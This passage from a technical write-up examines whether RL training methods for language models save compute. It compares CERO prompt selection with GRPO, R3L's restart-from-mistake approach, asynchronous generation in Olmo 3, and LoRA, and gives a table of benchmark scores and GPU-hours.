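Discarding uninformative groups during training does not reduce the number of responses generated, and it can change the balance of the training data. In an unreleased experiment, Raj and colleagues mixed prompts scored by a reward model with prompts that a program could check, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Filtering removed 35% to 49% of the program-checked groups and none of the others, so the ratio in the remaining training data was about 80 to 20.

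### Better results for the same GPU-hours

*CERO* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses prompts during training. It keeps a running estimate of each prompt's success rate p and favours prompts with a high p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. It also sets how much of a fixed total budget to spend in each round and gives lower priority to prompts it has already used often.

They compared CERO with GRPO on three models. Both methods generated 256,000 answers per run. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

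| Model | GRPO score | CERO score | GRPO GPU-hours | CERO GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.19 | 32.81 | 17.57 | 16.94 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.26 | 45.36 | 36.89 | 36.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.22 | 41.81 | 31.72 | 31.46 |

CERO scored 1.6 to 2.6 points higher but reduced GPU-hours by less than 4%. Each GPU-hour figure comes from a single run, and CERO made slightly fewer updates, so this is effectively no saving. On the smallest model, the time per generated token was identical. The lack of saving is unsurprising because the method changes which prompts the model answers, not the number of answers.

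CERO could still save compute if it reached GRPO's final score with fewer answers, but Zong and colleagues did not test this. The choice of prompts seems to matter. When they kept CERO's compute schedule but assigned its groups to random prompts, the average score fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

### Restarting from a mistake

R3L, a method from Shi and colleagues, is designed to get more from each failed attempt. The model writes half the usual number of answers, looks for the step where a failed one went wrong, and tries again from there. The method also drops the KL penalty and the reference model.

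On maths problems with Qwen3-4B, R3L reduced generation time per step by a third, from 1,148 to 774 seconds. Training time rose from 121 to 226 seconds because R3L also trains the model to find and correct mistakes. The combined time fell by 21%. In three other tests, which used a smaller model or a simulated household task, it fell by only 3% to 4%.

Restarting may contribute little even to the 21% saving. Each maths answer counts as a single step, so the model has no earlier steps to reuse. Shi and colleagues attribute this saving to removing the reference model, which a developer could also do in ordinary GRPO.

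### Generating while the model trains

In asynchronous training, some chips keep generating answers while others update the model. Olmo 3's developers used this method and sent new weights to the generating chips without waiting for unfinished answers. They also started a new answer as soon as one finished, which avoided an estimated 54% waste from differences in answer length. But the training chips were still idle three-quarters of the time, so the bottleneck remained. Adding more generating chips helps only up to a point, because a long answer still has to be generated one token at a time.

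Asynchronous training also generates some answers with slightly older weights. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of this by updating the generating model every ten training steps instead of every step. GRPO's score on GSM8K rose from 47% to 69%, but its training on the household task collapsed. Chen and colleagues found that reasonably fresh samples limit forgetting, which is another reason for caution, although their stale samples were much older than those in a typical asynchronous run.

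### What LoRA can save

LoRA mainly saves memory. Cheng and colleagues needed 32 GPUs to train all of the larger model's weights on preference data, but ran reinforcement learning with LoRA on 16 GPUs of the same type. With LoRA, training with a KL penalty also doesn't require storing a separate reference model, because switching off the added weights recovers the original one.

The saving in computation is smaller. The trainer no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights, which removes about two of the six training operations and lowers the total from ten to eight. The model still has to generate every answer. In the main stage for the larger Cantonese model, everything other than generation took only 13% of the time, so eliminating the updates entirely would have shortened the run by at most 13%. In image models, where the update can take longer than generation, reducing the update's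 computation can save much more time.
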